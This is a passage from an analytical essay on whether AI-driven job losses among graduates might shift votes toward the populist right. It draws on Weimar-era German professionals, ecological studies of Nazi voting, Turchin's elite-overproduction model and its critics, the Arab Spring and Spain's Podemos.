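|---|---|---|---|---|
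| Starting case | 40% | 33% | 3 points | 0.4 points |
| Fear as low as in Gallup's survey of US workers | 40% | 14% | 3 points | 0.2 points |
| Low end of the range for Knotz's estimate | 40% | 33% | 0.5 points | 0.1 points |
| High end of that range | 40% | 33% | 5.5 points | 0.7 points |
| Twice as many graduates feel at risk | 40% | 67% | 3 points | 0.8 points |
| Twice as many, with the high estimate | 40% | 67% | 5.5 points | 1.5 points |

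Only in the last case is the effect as large as most estimates for robots and imports. All six cases assume that fear causes the whole difference in support. If half of that difference reflects the pessimism of people who already favoured the populist right, every figure in the last column halves. The calculation also includes all graduates. If educated professionals, more narrowly defined, are a quarter of voters, the starting case falls to about 0.25 points.

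A third of graduates felt at risk in 2022, so the populist right's support that year already included any effect of their fear. The starting case is therefore not a forecast of new votes. Future gains would require more graduates to feel at risk, or their fear to affect their votes more. If the share who feel at risk doubled, the total effect would be 0.8 points, but only 0.4 of that would be a new gain for the populist right.

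If Knotz's less certain estimate for the left is also right, the worried graduates who give the populist right 3 extra points give the left 2 fewer. The gap between the two then shifts in the populist right's favor by 5 points among those graduates and by about 0.7 points nationally. Trump beat Clinton in Pennsylvania in 2016 by about 0.7 points, but in a country with several parties, many of these votes would not affect who governs.

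Losing a job could affect a person's vote more than fearing its loss, but far fewer people would be affected. Suppose that AI put one graduate in twenty out of work and that this made them 10 percentage points more likely to vote for the populist right, over three times Knotz's estimate for fear. If graduates were 40% of voters, the national shift would be 0.40 × 0.05 × 10, or 0.2 points. Job losses would change the national vote by several points only if they affected a large share of graduates or changed the votes of many people who had not lost work.

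## How did German professionals respond to the job crisis before 1933?

German lawyers, teachers and engineers lost income, career openings and status in the last years of the Weimar Republic, the democracy that lasted from 1918 until Hitler took power in 1933. Many asked the state to keep competitors out of their professions, above all newcomers, Jews and women. A minority, most of them young, joined Nazi organisations before 1933, and a few turned to the socialist left. How the rest voted is uncertain, because election records do not separate them from other voters.

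### Too many graduates and too little work

The historian Jarausch's essay *The Perils of Professionalism* (2012, first published in 1986) compares three professions. Most lawyers worked for themselves, secondary-school teachers worked for the state, and most engineers worked for companies.

The legal profession had been growing more crowded for decades. From 1878, anyone who had passed the state examinations could practise as a lawyer, so graduates who found no post as a judge or official could open a practice instead. According to Sander (2005), in *Ausbildung, Arbeitsmarkt und Politik der Juristen in Deutschland 1800-1945*, Germany had about 4,300 lawyers in 1882 and about 19,000 in 1933. The number of residents per lawyer fell from about 10,000 to 3,400, while the number of judges grew only as fast as the population. Sander suggests that lawyers' incomes may have held up because civil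 cases tripled. But the number of lawyers grew faster, and the average caseload fell from about 765 a year to about 540. During the Depression, fewer people used lawyers' services, and lawyers' incomes fell.

Public jobs were already hard to get before the Depression. Germany stopped hiring for many public posts in 1924, when qualified jurists were waiting up to nine years for a permanent position. After 1929 the state had even less money. Jarausch (2002) recalls in *The Conundrum of Complicity* that several thousand trainee teachers, including his own parents, waited as long as a decade for a post. Industry laid off engineers by the tens of thousands. The shortage of jobs drove more young people into the universities, which soon produced still more graduates looking for work.

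Officials who kept their posts took large pay cuts, of between a third and a half of salary according to the 1986 essay and about a third according to the later lecture. The cuts were part of a wider austerity programme, which some economists also link to the Nazi vote.

### Why people with jobs felt ruined

The Depression hit professionals less hard than many other workers. In *Abogados, maestros e ingenieros*, a Spanish summary of his book on lawyers, teachers and engineers, Jarausch estimates that 40,000 to 50,000 professionals were out of work. Germany had about 350,000 university graduates in professional occupations, so roughly 11% to 14% were unemployed if the two figures cover the same people. About 18% of the whole workforce was unemployed in 1933, and many manual workers had little to fall back on.

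Jarausch explains professionals' sharp reaction by relative deprivation. Their self-respect depended on a way of life that was *standesgemäß*, or suited to their rank. A secondary-school teacher who lost a third of his salary, for example, still earned a regular income, but he might have to dismiss the maid and tell his son that the family could not pay for university. He measured his position against what a man of his education expected, so it was little comfort that a dismissed steelworker was much worse off.

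The evidence for this explanation is indirect. There are no opinion surveys from the time, and Jarausch draws heavily on professional journals, official files and party membership records. The journals show what an association's officers and active members wanted colleagues to think, but they show less about what inactive members thought.

In the journals, many professionals wrote of a crisis of law, of culture or of technology, as if the whole country had suffered the damage done to their own occupation. Jarausch adds that they blamed the republic for it. The democratic parties had little to offer them. Social Democrats proposed to spread the hardship among everyone affected, but most professionals rejected collective solutions. Liberals advised graduates to work harder and compete for the few remaining posts, though competition could not create new ones.

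Closing the professions to newcomers was more attractive, because those already inside could hope for relief. Some professionals wanted a general limit on numbers, while others wanted to exclude women, whom the professions had only recently admitted, or Jews.

Competition alone does not easily explain these demands. Sander found only 79 women among the 19,000 lawyers in practice in 1932, so excluding them would have helped almost nobody. Jews, as defined by religion in the German census, were 16% of lawyers but only about 0.6% of teachers and 0.7% of engineers. Their share of students at Prussian universities had fallen from 9.4% in 1894/95 to 4.7% in 1931/32. Antisemitism had been spreading in German universities since the late 1870s, long before the surplus of graduates became acute. The crisis made people more willing to act on that prejudice and let them present exclusion as an employment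 policy.

These demands also matter apart from voting, because a lawyer who wanted the state to bar Jewish colleagues had given up the principle of equal rights, whichever party he supported. People could think the government had handled the Depression badly without giving up that principle.

### Who joined the Nazi leagues, and when

The established professional associations could not end the crisis, and some members looked for alternatives. A few joined left-wing groups such as the Republican Lawyers' League and the Association of Socialist Teachers. More joined Nazi leagues, which activists founded for teachers between 1926 and 1929, for lawyers in 1928 and for architects and engineers in 1931. Nazi students had more success than any of these groups and took control of the national student association in the summer of 1931.

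The leagues were still small in early 1933. The jurists' league had about 1,500 members, the teachers' league about 11,000 and the engineers' league several thousand. Even if every member of the jurists' league had been a practising lawyer, they would have made up only 8% of the profession, and the league also admitted judges and other jurists. The teachers' league had fewer than 4% of the roughly 300,000 members it later had under Hitler, when teachers who stayed out risked their jobs.

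Professionals who joined the Nazi Party early were disproportionately born between about 1898 and 1912 and were trying to start careers when there were no posts. Protestants joined more readily than Catholics. Among teachers, trainees and primary-school staff, who had less prestige than secondary-school teachers, were the most likely to join. Many of the jurists who joined had doctorates but only modest practices. Veterinarians, foresters and technicians joined more often than members of the older professions. This difference may partly reflect legal bans on party membership, which could have kept some sympathetic officials from joining.

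Membership numbers therefore understate sympathy for the Nazis, but it is unclear by how much. In the lecture, Jarausch describes those who responded to Hitler before 1933 as "a small but growing minority". In the earlier essay, he writes that by January 1933 most professionals wanted more energetic action from the new cabinet. Both can be true, since many people who had never joined a Nazi league, and perhaps had never voted for the party, were ready to give its government a chance because the previous ones had failed them. Thousands more joined once Hitler was in power, often for the sake of their careers.

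### What the professions lost after 1933

Many professionals hoped that the new regime would restore their old position, and it gave them some of what they had asked for. A law against overcrowding restricted the number of students, limited women to a tenth of the number of men, and set a quota of 1.5% for Jews. The government dismissed Jewish and left-wing public servants, at first sparing Jews who had served in the war or held their posts since before 1914. The lawyers' and engineers' associations themselves expelled "undesirable" members. Sander estimates that about 4,400 lawyers, nearly a quarter of the profession, lost the right to practise in 1933. Most were Jewish or of Jewish descent.

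Work and pay then recovered, helped by rearmament and the removal of competitors. In 1935 the state lifted its freeze on hiring teachers, and by 1939 a Nazi legal official acknowledged that lawyers' incomes had risen.

In return, the professions lost control over their own affairs. In May 1933, delegates of the lawyers' association agreed to merge it into the Nazi league, hoping to keep some independence, but the association ceased to exist that December. Secondary-school teachers held out until 1936, partly because they refused to share an organisation with primary-school teachers. The engineers' groups came under a Nazi umbrella body in 1937. Officials redefined lawyers as servants of justice first and representatives of their clients second, and people had no legal recourse against the acts of Hitler or the party. Teachers had to teach racial doctrine, and some of their pupils and colleagues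 were informers.

Some professionals resisted, including lawyers who kept defending the regime's opponents and risked disbarment. Most complained but adapted. Jarausch concludes that they chose "material security over professional freedom", and that the professions helped run a system they might have obstructed.

The conduct of German professionals after 1933 is limited evidence for the argument that disaffected professionals endanger democracy through the institutions they staff. It cannot explain the republic's fall, because the republic had collapsed before most of them had to choose whether to comply. It does show that courts and schools kept working for a government that had abolished the rules they were supposed to uphold. But by then the dictatorship could dismiss or imprison their staff, so it is difficult to tell how much of the compliance came from earlier economic grievances.

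### Who voted for Hitler?

The Nazi Party's share of the vote rose from 2.6% in 1928 to 37.3% in July 1932. Ballots did not record voters' occupations and there were no reliable surveys, so researchers have to infer how occupational groups voted from the results in each district, which is called *ecological inference*. King, Rosen and colleagues (2008), in *Ordinary Economic Voting Behavior in the Extraordinary Election of Adolf Hitler*, did this using the totals for 681 districts that covered almost the whole country. For each district, they knew how many people belonged to each of five occupational groups and how many fell into each of six voting categories, one of which combined small-party voters with non-voters.

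District totals can show roughly how a group voted if the group makes up most of the district. In a hypothetical district with 900 self-employed voters and 100 employees, suppose the Nazis win 600 votes. Even if all 100 employees voted Nazi, the other 500 votes must have come from the self-employed, so between 56% and 67% of the self-employed voted Nazi. If the district instead had 200 self-employed voters and 800 employees, the 600 Nazi voters could include all of the self-employed or none of them.

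Most real districts are closer to the second case, so researchers also look for patterns across districts. If the Nazi share is higher where there are more shopkeepers, the shopkeepers may be voting Nazi, or it may be the employees in those towns. Assuming from this pattern alone that it is the shopkeepers is called the *ecological fallacy*. King and colleagues reduced this danger with a statistical model that combined patterns across districts with the limits on what was arithmetically possible in each one. They also ran the model separately in six types of area, defined by religion and unemployment, so that they did not have to assume that a Protestant farmer and a Catholic shopkeeper in the Ruhr behaved alike.

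In their results, people hurt by the Depression voted differently depending on whether they were unemployed. The unemployed supported the Nazis less than the average voter did and turned to the Communists, especially in Catholic areas, or to the Social Democrats in Protestant ones. The self-employed, who had lost income but were unlikely to become unemployed, supported the Nazis far more than average in most areas. In Protestant districts, so did domestic workers and people helping in family businesses or on family farms. In Catholic districts with low or medium unemployment, domestic workers stayed loyal to the Catholic Centre Party, whose local welfare and church organisations gave them practical help. Blue-collar and white-collar employees moved to the Nazis at about the same rate as the country as a whole.

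King and colleagues explain the split by what each group stood to gain. Unemployed people wanted benefits and work, which the left promised. Shopkeepers with falling sales had property to protect and could not claim unemployment pay. The Nazis defended private property, attacked big business and promised to revive trade. Kurer found a similar pattern in recent decades. Routine workers who kept threatened jobs leaned towards the populist right, while those who lost their jobs leaned left or stopped voting.

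The direction of these results is more reliable than their size. For each district, the model estimated 30 shares from 11 known totals. It implies that nearly every self-employed person in Protestant areas with high unemployment voted Nazi in July 1932, which is hard to believe of any large group. It also implies that the self-employed in Catholic areas with high unemployment strongly supported the Social Democrats and the Centre Party, a result the researchers could not explain.

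The study's greatest limitation here is that it does not measure professionals separately. King and colleagues write of "self-employed shopkeepers and professionals", but the census category also contains artisans and small farmers, about 5.3 million people altogether. The country's 19,000 lawyers were fewer than one in 250 of them. Salaried teachers, officials and engineers fall into the white-collar group, which voted close to the average. The study therefore supports the idea that people with something to lose turned to the Nazis, but the claim that lawyers did so is a guess based on their census category.

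More than 97% of the unemployed in the study had been blue-collar or white-collar workers, and there were too few jobless graduates to affect the estimates. Jarausch's evidence on league members suggests that young professionals without posts were unusually open to the Nazis. Graduates who have never found a post may still expect one, and may feel closer to the profession that shut them out than to unemployed workers. If so, the leftward turn of the unemployed in 1932 is a poor guide to how jobless graduates would vote.

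Other scholars have described Nazi voters differently, according to King and colleagues' review of the literature. Seymour Lipset saw the typical Nazi voter as a self-employed, middle-class Protestant who lived on a farm or in a small community. Richard Hamilton argued that the party's core support came from the upper and upper middle classes. If he is right, professionals were probably well represented among Nazi voters. Hamilton examined the housing in about two dozen areas that voted solidly for the party, so he could be fairly certain who the Nazi voters there were. But areas that voted so heavily for one party may differ from the rest of Germany.

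Jürgen Falter regarded the Nazis as a "people's party of protest", with a middle-class core and substantial support from workers and the upper classes. Thomas Childers also stressed the breadth of their appeal. King and colleagues accept that the party gained in almost every group, but reply that this happens in most elections when a party surges, so it cannot show what was distinctive about Nazi voters. Much of the disagreement is over emphasis, since Falter describes the whole Nazi electorate while King and colleagues identify who shifted most toward the party. Both accounts are compatible with a large difference by religion. King and colleagues estimate Nazi support at 44% among Protestants and 16% among Catholics.

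Whichever account is right, there were too few professionals for their votes alone to bring the Nazis to power. Those 350,000 graduates were about 1% of a workforce of 32 million, while the Nazis won the votes of 31% of all eligible voters in July 1932. If professionals contributed out of proportion to their numbers, they did so through organising, writing, legal work and the respectability they gave the party.

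### How like today was it?

In 1986, Jarausch warned against taking the comparison with Weimar so far as to suggest that American professions were about to collaborate with fascism. He thought the more general danger was that professions might put their income and status above the people they served. Several features of the German case limit what we can learn from it about AI.

The republic was little more than a decade old when the Depression began, and King and colleagues doubt that voters were attached enough to its parties to stay with them through such hardship. Many professionals had also built their careers under the monarchy, when the state raised teachers' pay to the level of judges' and recognised engineering as an academic subject. They could compare the republic with a regime they remembered as treating them better. Lawyers in Britain or the United States today have no such memory,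 although some younger democracies in eastern Europe are closer to the German case.

The economic collapse was also far deeper than anything AI has caused. German industrial output fell by 40%, and six million people were unemployed in 1933. The Nazis never won a majority in a free election, but they became the largest party by drawing votes from discontented farmers, shopkeepers, servants and former non-voters. Professionals were a small part of their vote. AI could hurt graduates while the rest of the economy grows. An extremist party would then have fewer other discontented voters to draw on, but graduates' relative deprivation might be worse, because they would be falling behind other workers as well as their own expectations. Graduates are also a much larger share of the electorate than in 1932, so their votes would have more effect on the result.

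The banking crisis of 1931 suggests that economic loss increased support for the Nazis more where people had someone to blame. Doerr, Gissler and colleagues (2020), in *From Finance to Fascism*, studied 205 German towns and cities after two of the country's largest banks, Danatbank and Dresdner Bank, failed. Places that depended on either bank suffered similar falls in income. Danatbank had a well-known Jewish manager, Jakob Goldschmidt, and the Nazi vote rose by up to 2.5 percentage points more in towns exposed to its failure. There was no such increase in towns exposed to the failure of Dresdner Bank, which had no prominent Jewish leaders. The effect of Danatbank's collapse was larger in places with a history of persecuting Jews.

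The sample is only two banks, which may have differed in ways other than their managers' religion. However, Doerr and colleagues found that the towns tied to Danatbank had been neither poorer nor more favourable to the Nazis beforehand. The study covers whole towns rather than professionals, but its findings fit what happened in the professions, where a general shortage of work led to a campaign against particular colleagues.

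The German surplus came from the number of students, the state's hiring decisions and then the Depression, not from automation. Sander shows that German jurists had gone through similar surpluses since the 1830s, because governments hired in waves. After a wave, few officials reached retirement age for years, so posts became scarce, and students eventually stayed away until there was a shortage again. Something similar happened after 1933. Student numbers fell from about 128,000 in 1932 to about 57,500 in 1938, and by 1937 the last unemployed graduates had found teaching posts. Nazi restrictions, the low birth rate of the First World War and better openings elsewhere all contributed to this fall, which had begun before the restrictions took effect.

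Barring newcomers could therefore seem a rational, if unjust, way to get through a bad decade. A trainee teacher in 1932 could expect vacancies when older colleagues retired. But if software takes over the work of junior lawyers or analysts, retirements may not create vacancies, and excluding rival graduates would not bring the work back. Professions might instead press the state to reserve certain tasks for humans, which would not require taking rights away from colleagues.

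## Does a surplus of educated job seekers usually cause unrest?

A surplus of educated job seekers does not usually cause serious unrest. Germany had four such surpluses between the 1780s and the 1930s, and two passed without an uprising. Educated people who earn less than their peers do protest more, and surpluses have preceded several revolutions. But most of those revolutions were against autocracies, and discontented graduates have joined the left as well as the right.

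### Unemployable graduates

The economist Joseph Schumpeter gave the best-known early version of the theory in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942). He argued that a graduate easily becomes "psychically unemployable in manual occupations" without becoming fit for professional work. He attributed this unfitness to poor teaching or to a lack of ability, which does not stop people passing exams, and he expected both problems to grow as more people went to university. An essayist at Mises Wire, a free-market website, takes him to mean that university often convinces people that ordinary work is beneath them.

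Schumpeter thought that such people came to resent the society that had no place for them. In his view, they could not create a mass movement alone, but they could give discontented workers arguments and leaders. A writer in National Review thought Schumpeter had anticipated Occupy Wall Street, the 2011 protests against the financial industry, by almost 70 years.

The professionals whom AI might displace differ from the graduates Schumpeter described, who had never been able to do professional work. A lawyer who loses her job to software may have done that work well for years. Schumpeter was also explaining hostility to capitalism, which many committed democrats have shared.

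The historian Lenore O'Boyle argued in *The Problem of an Excess of Educated Men in Western Europe, 1800–1850* (1970) that Germany and France educated more men than their governments, churches and professions could employ, while Britain's industrial economy offered educated men more openings. Germany and France had revolutions in 1848 and Britain did not. But Britain also had a strong parliament and had extended the vote in 1832, so comparing these three countries cannot isolate the effect of the surplus.

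### How Turchin calculates the pressure

Turchin's term for the problem is *elite overproduction*, which means that a society has more people who hold or want elite positions than it has positions to give them. His theory develops a model that the sociologist Jack Goldstone first published in 1986. Turchin and Korotayev (2020), in *The 2010 structural-demographic forecast for the 2010–2020 decade*, describe the version for the United States. It multiplies three components to produce a "Political Stress Indicator":

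political stress = mass mobilisation potential × elite mobilisation potential × state fiscal distress

Each component is itself a product:

mass mobilisation potential = (1 ÷ relative wage) × share of people living in cities × share of people aged 20 to 29

elite mobilisation potential = (1 ÷ relative elite income) × (number of elites ÷ number of government posts)

state fiscal distress = (national debt ÷ GDP) × share of people who distrust the government

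The relative wage is a worker's wage divided by GDP per person, and relative elite income is an average elite member's income, also divided by GDP per person. Suppose, with invented figures, that workers receive 60% of national income and an elite of 1% of the population receives the other 40%. The average elite member then has 40 times the average income. A generation later, the workers' share has fallen to 50% and the elite has doubled to 2% of the population. The elite's total share has grown, but its average member now has only 25 times the average income. That drop multiplies elite mobilisation potential by 1.6 (40 ÷ 25). Twice as many people are also competing for the same number of government posts, which doubles the potential, bringing it to 3.2 times its earlier level.

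Turchin multiplies the three components, so a surplus of elites adds little to the total where workers are well paid, government debt is low and people trust the government. His theory therefore does not predict that a surplus of graduates would cause unrest by itself.

Nor does the model count graduates or job seekers. It calculates the size of the elite from wages:

yearly change in the elite's share of the population = a constant × (threshold wage − relative wage) ÷ relative wage

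When the relative wage falls below the threshold, employers keep more of what workers produce and more people become rich. The model divides what workers do not receive among the members of the elite. Low wages make the elite richer at first, but its growth eventually makes its average member poorer. The model assumes that low wages produce too large an elite, and does not measure whether lawyers or academics are struggling to find posts.

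In 2010 Turchin predicted growing instability in the United States and western Europe over the next decade. Turchin and Korotayev later checked this against an international archive's counts of riots and anti-government demonstrations. Both became about ten times more frequent in the United States after 2010, and they also increased sharply in Britain, France, Italy and Spain. The prediction went against the trend at the time, since unrest had been declining for 25 to 40 years, depending on the country.

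The forecast is weaker evidence about elites than about unrest. Unrest rose in five countries at about the same time, soon after a worldwide financial crisis, and only the United States and Britain had their own models. The index also includes distrust of government, and people who distrust their government can be expected to demonstrate against it. In the United States, peaceful demonstrations were five times as common as riots after 2010. Peaceful demonstration is a democratic right, so the rise in unrest does not show that the demonstrators had turned against democracy.

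### Who counts as elite?

Critics complain that Turchin's definition of the elite keeps changing. According to a review in Compact, his 2023 book *End Times* first defines the elite as the richest tenth of the population, then adds people who hold any of four kinds of power, including physical coercion and bureaucratic control. *Structural-demographic analysis of the Qing Dynasty (1644–1912) collapse in China* uses a third definition, the part of the population from which the state recruited its officials. Some variation is reasonable because elites differ between societies, but a researcher who can choose the definition after seeing the history can find a surplus almost anywhere.

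Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* separates two claims that Turchin's critics think he confuses. The first is that many graduates cannot reach the comfortable life they expected. The essay disputes this, noting that only about 5% of recent American graduates aged 22 to 27 were unemployed and that Americans were no more likely to be underemployed than three decades earlier. The second is that too many people want a few prestigious posts. The essay accepts this but argues that it is not new, since new history PhDs outnumbered academic openings about as badly in the 1970s. It adds that most of Trump's new supporters were working-class voters, not frustrated academics. These are good reasons to doubt that a surplus of graduates explains recent American politics. However, the unemployment figures date from around 2024, and hiring of young people in occupations exposed to AI has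 weakened further since.

In *The structural-demographic theory revisited*, Georgescu (2023) replaced the model's calculated figures for elites with measured ones. In the model, elite income peaks around 1987 and then falls steeply, but in census data the share of income going to the richest fifth of households rose steadily. When Georgescu put this share into the index, along with the proportion of households earning more than $150,000, the index stayed flat instead of climbing after 2010.

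Her figures on the richest fifth's share of income cannot show whether too many people are trying to join that group, because it always contains a fifth of households. A second test used the number of law students and the pay of law graduates. Law graduates' average income fell to 75% of its pre-crisis level by 2011 but reached 154% in 2019, and the number of law students per head of population declined after 2009. With these figures, the index peaked in 2010 and was otherwise mostly flat. Average pay can hide the large group of law graduates on much lower salaries, but the result is hard to reconcile with a growing surplus of lawyers in the 2010s.

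### Cases and predictions

Theorists have mostly studied societies that had a crisis. Turchin and Korotayev list 21 investigations, including the English Civil War, the French Revolution and the fall of the Roman Republic. Judging by the titles, only one, on Britain after 1832, examined why a country stayed stable. Researchers who start from revolutions and look back for crowded elites can't learn how often elites were crowded without a revolution following. *A review essay on End Times* (Goldstone, 2023) reports Turchin's finding that the pattern led to revolution, civil war or some other breakdown in 75% of past cases. That figure comes from a database of societies that had already entered the crisis phase, so it has the same limitation.

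The theory is also hard to refute because it distinguishes pressures, which build slowly, from triggers such as a police killing, which nobody can predict. If the pressure is high and no unrest follows, a defender can say that the trigger has not yet come. Díaz-Téllez and Mejía-Ríos (2026), in *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, counted 35 works on the theory and found that researchers had applied it more often than they had tested it.

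Turchin rejects this criticism. In *on testing theories in history*, he writes that the thesis "has fared quite well in empirical tests" and cites his work on the United States since 1789. The Persuasion essay disputes part of that evidence. Turchin's model implies that instability in four northern states grew in the 1850s and 1860s, but according to the essay, his count of riots and similar events there peaked between about 1825 and 1835 and then fell.

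Even supporters accept that the same pressures can lead to different outcomes. Goldstone, who describes himself as "anything but an objective reviewer", discusses Turchin's comparison of three former Soviet countries. Mass protests broke out in Russia in 2011 and Belarus in 2020, but both governments survived because the army and senior officials stayed loyal. In Ukraine in 2014, these elites split and the president fled. By this account, people who already held posts influenced the outcome more than those seeking them.

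### Four German surpluses

The German record covers every surplus over a long period, so it avoids the problem of studying only crises. Titze (1982), in *Enrollment Expansion and Academic Overcrowding in Germany*, used university records to identify four periods when graduates outnumbered posts. Titze did not study the political effects of these surpluses, so the last column of this table adds well-known events.

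| Surplus | Who struggled to find posts | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1780s to early 1800s | Protestant clergy and jurists | No uprising in Prussia, which lost a war to Napoleon in 1806 |
| 1820s to 1840s | Mainly Protestant clergy, also jurists and secondary-school teachers | Revolutions of 1848 |
| 1880s and 1890s | Almost every academic profession except the Catholic clergy | No uprising, but the government made it harder for poorer students to enter university |
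| 1920s and 1930s | Tens of thousands of graduates in many fields | Hitler took power in 1933, during the Depression |

Even the German revolution of 1848 fits the theory only loosely. Titze reports that the surplus of jurists had ended by the mid-1830s, while the surplus of Protestant clergy lasted into the 1840s. Yet judges, officials, lawyers and professors far outnumbered clergymen in the revolution's Frankfurt parliament, and most of them already had careers. Bad harvests had also raised food prices, which helps explain why peasants and craftsmen rebelled. Educated men supplied many of the revolution's leaders and its demand for a constitution, but a shortage of posts was probably only a minor reason for their involvement.

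The surplus of the 1880s and 1890s is the clearest evidence against the theory. It affected thousands of people and more professions than any before it, but the German Empire survived until its defeat in war in 1918. Its political effect was on government policy. Bismarck's government feared that education would spread too far just as workers were organising, so it raised fees and cut student support to keep out students from poorer families. It also created only 702 permanent posts for secondary-school teachers in twelve years, half as many as in the twelve years before.

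Students adapted quickly. At the end of the 1870s, one in four graduates of the *Gymnasium*, the academic secondary school, entered the faculty that trained teachers. A decade later, only one in ten did. Many chose theology instead, because the churches still needed clergy. When theology also filled up, students from poorer families were the most likely to stay away. The share of Protestant theology students whose fathers were farmers or small businessmen fell from 39% to 20%, while the share whose fathers were officials or pastors rose from 55% to 72%. Many of the people with the least to fall back on therefore never became unemployed graduates. Schools then added 3,724 permanent teaching posts between 1899 and 1913.

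This adjustment works only if some professions are still hiring. A German student could move from teaching to theology in 1885, but had fewer alternatives in 1932, when nearly every field was overcrowded. If AI reduced openings in law, finance and software at the same time, graduates' situation would be closer to that of 1932.

Titze's history is also a reason to be careful with claims of a surplus. Members of a profession may call it overcrowded because they want fewer competitors. In the 1880s and 1890s, the few experts who pointed out that shortages regularly followed surpluses met hostility from people who thought such claims damaged professional interests. Wilhelm Lexis, who advised the Prussian government on student numbers, eventually gave up his view that there were too many doctors.

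### Schooling without jobs

The political scientist Samuel Huntington expected the danger to be greatest where education grew much faster than skilled work. He wrote in 1968 that "alienated university graduates prepare revolutions", while people with less schooling planned coups or caused smaller disturbances. One of his examples, cited in the Persuasion essay, was South Korea, where law schools produced about eighteen times as many graduates in 1960 as the profession could absorb. That April, student protests over a rigged election forced out the authoritarian president, Syngman Rhee. An elected government replaced him, but the army overthrew it a year later.

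*Why was the Arab World Poised for Revolution?* (Campante and Chor, 2012) found a similar mismatch between schooling and jobs before the Arab Spring, the uprisings that began in Tunisia in December 2010. Eight of the 20 countries where average schooling had risen most since 1980, including Tunisia, Egypt and Libya, belonged to the Arab League. Many of the countries with large protests also had high unemployment. Kuwait, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates had low unemployment and no mass protests, although schooling had also grown quickly in Qatar and the Emirates.

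Wages also suggest that higher education had a low financial return in Egypt. Egyptians with some university education who moved to the United States earned more than 13 times as much as similar people who stayed in Egypt. Among those with no more than secondary schooling, migrants earned ten times as much.

Campante and Chor explain why educated job seekers might protest by comparing what people can gain from work and from politics. Education gives people skills they can use in both. A well-paid engineer who spends a week at demonstrations gives up a week of good earnings, while an unemployed engineer gives up very little. In a survey of 40 countries from 2005 to 2007, people with some secondary education were more willing to demonstrate where schooling had grown quickly, but only if unemployment was also high.

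The comparison between countries has limits. The rich Gulf states had oil money to spend on their citizens, which could have prevented unrest whatever the state of the job market. The schooling figures cover everyone over 15, so we can learn little from them about lawyers or engineers. Even Mohamed Bouazizi, the street vendor whose suicide began the protests, was not a university graduate, despite rumours that he was. Campante and Chor caution that they have not established a causal link.

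Campante and Chor's later study of individuals, *The People Want the Fall of the Regime* (2014), is better evidence. They used surveys of more than 190,000 people in 84 countries or territories. They predicted each person's place in the national income distribution from age, education and other characteristics, then subtracted the prediction from the person's actual place. A graduate predicted to be in the eighth income decile but actually in the fifth has a gap of minus three. This gap is close to a measure of relative deprivation. Among educated people, those with more negative gaps were more likely to join demonstrations, strikes, boycotts or occupations of buildings, but not to sign petitions or discuss politics.

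Campante and Chor suggest that disappointed people may be angry and may also have less to lose by spending time on protest. The result held after they adjusted for how dissatisfied people said they were, so anger is probably not the whole explanation. It also held after adjusting for religiosity and position on the left–right scale. But the surveys questioned each person only once, so they can't rule out that some people earn less because they put politics ahead of their careers.

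The study also compared more than 120 countries between 1976 and 2010. Where secondary schooling was high and the economy weak, leaders lost power more often, and countries tended to become more democratic afterwards. The opposite happened in Germany in 1933. Educated, disappointed people may therefore threaten whatever government they have, which for most of history has not been a democracy.

The Arab protesters also did not secure lasting democracy by removing autocrats. An essay published by the Economic Research Forum describes how the uprisings were followed by counter-revolution, civil war and failed states. Tunisia became a democracy, but its president suspended parliament in 2021 and has since ruled with few checks.

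### Insecure graduates in Europe after 2008

The financial crisis of 2008 left many young graduates in southern Europe unemployed or on short contracts. In Spain, more than half of the people under 25 who wanted work could not find it in 2012 and 2013. In *High-Skilled Outsiders?* (2015), Häusermann, Kurer and Schwander studied insecure graduates across Europe. Outsiders are people whose kind of job carries a high risk of unemployment or temporary work. Insecure graduates wanted more redistribution than secure ones, and their opinions on social policy were closer to those of left-wing parties. The study does not show how they voted.

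In Spain, a new party drew on this discontent. In May 2011, young people, many of them students and graduates, occupied a central square in Madrid to protest against spending cuts and both main parties. Political scientists at a Madrid university founded Podemos, a left-wing populist party, in January 2014. At the end of 2015, Podemos and its allies won about a fifth of the national vote. Its supporters were younger than those of the established parties and included many graduates. Insecure work was only one reason for its success, because corruption scandals had also discredited the established parties.

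Podemos attacked established politicians as a privileged "caste", but it competed in elections and in 2020 joined a coalition government led by the Socialists. Its supporters had lost confidence in how Spanish democracy worked, but they used democratic means to change it. Their dissatisfaction is therefore no reason to think they had rejected democracy's rules.

Spain's experience differs from Knotz's 2022 survey, in which graduates who feared losing their jobs to technology were slightly more likely to support the populist right and no more likely to support the radical left. Three differences might explain this. Many Spanish graduates had failed to find secure work, while Knotz's respondents were mostly people with jobs who feared losing them. Spaniards could also blame banks and spending cuts, which left-wing parties were already attacking. And they had little choice on the radical right,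 because Vox did not enter the national parliament until 2019.

Who was in government may also have mattered. In 1848 educated Germans lived under conservative monarchies and demanded constitutions. The professionals who turned to the Nazis during the Weimar Republic lived under a democracy and blamed it. Spanish protesters in 2011 faced a Socialist government that was cutting spending, and many moved further left. Hostility to whoever is in power would explain these differences better than a fixed preference among graduates for the left or the right. If AI caused similar discontent, its political direction could depend heavily on which party held office when the jobs disappeared.

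## Do graduates' liberal values depend on their economic position?

Graduates' liberal values probably depend only partly on their economic position. In British studies, much of the difference in social attitudes between graduates and other people existed before the graduates went to university, and the effect of university itself seemed to last until at least their early forties. Graduates' opinions on taxes and welfare are more likely than their social attitudes to follow their incomes. But most graduates in these studies had not lost a career, so the evidence on how losing one would affect their values is indirect.

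A solicitor may believe in equal rights for minorities, oppose the death penalty and never have thought of voting for the radical right. She may hold these views because of what she learned and whom she met at university, in which case they could outlast her career. She may hold them because a secure, well-paid job makes it easy to be tolerant, in which case they may weaken if she loses it. Or she may already have held them at 16, and they may be part of the reason she went to university. In that case, losing her job would probably change them little.

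The extent to which graduates' liberal values depend on their economic position sets a rough limit on how far displaced graduates might move toward the populist right. In Knotz's survey, about 14% of graduates who felt safe from technology supported the populist right, compared with 22% to 24% of people without degrees. If good careers accounted for that whole gap, graduates who lost theirs might come to vote like people without degrees, a rise of 8 to 10 points. If careers accounted for a quarter of it, the rise would be about 2 points. These estimates leave out anger at the loss itself, which could push people further.

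### Before and after a degree

Scott (2022), in *Does university make you more liberal*, used a study that has followed people born in Britain during one week of April 1970. Participants answered questions about their values at 16, 26, 30 and 42, such as whether the death penalty is the right sentence for some crimes. Scott took the change in graduates' values over time and subtracted the change among people who did not get a degree. Suppose, with invented numbers, that future graduates fall from 50 to 38 on a scale of authoritarianism between 16 and 30, while other people fall from 60 to 56. The 10-point gap at 16 reflects who goes to university, so the estimate excludes it. The estimated effect of the degree is a fall of 8 points, which is the graduates' 12-point fall minus the others' 4-point fall.

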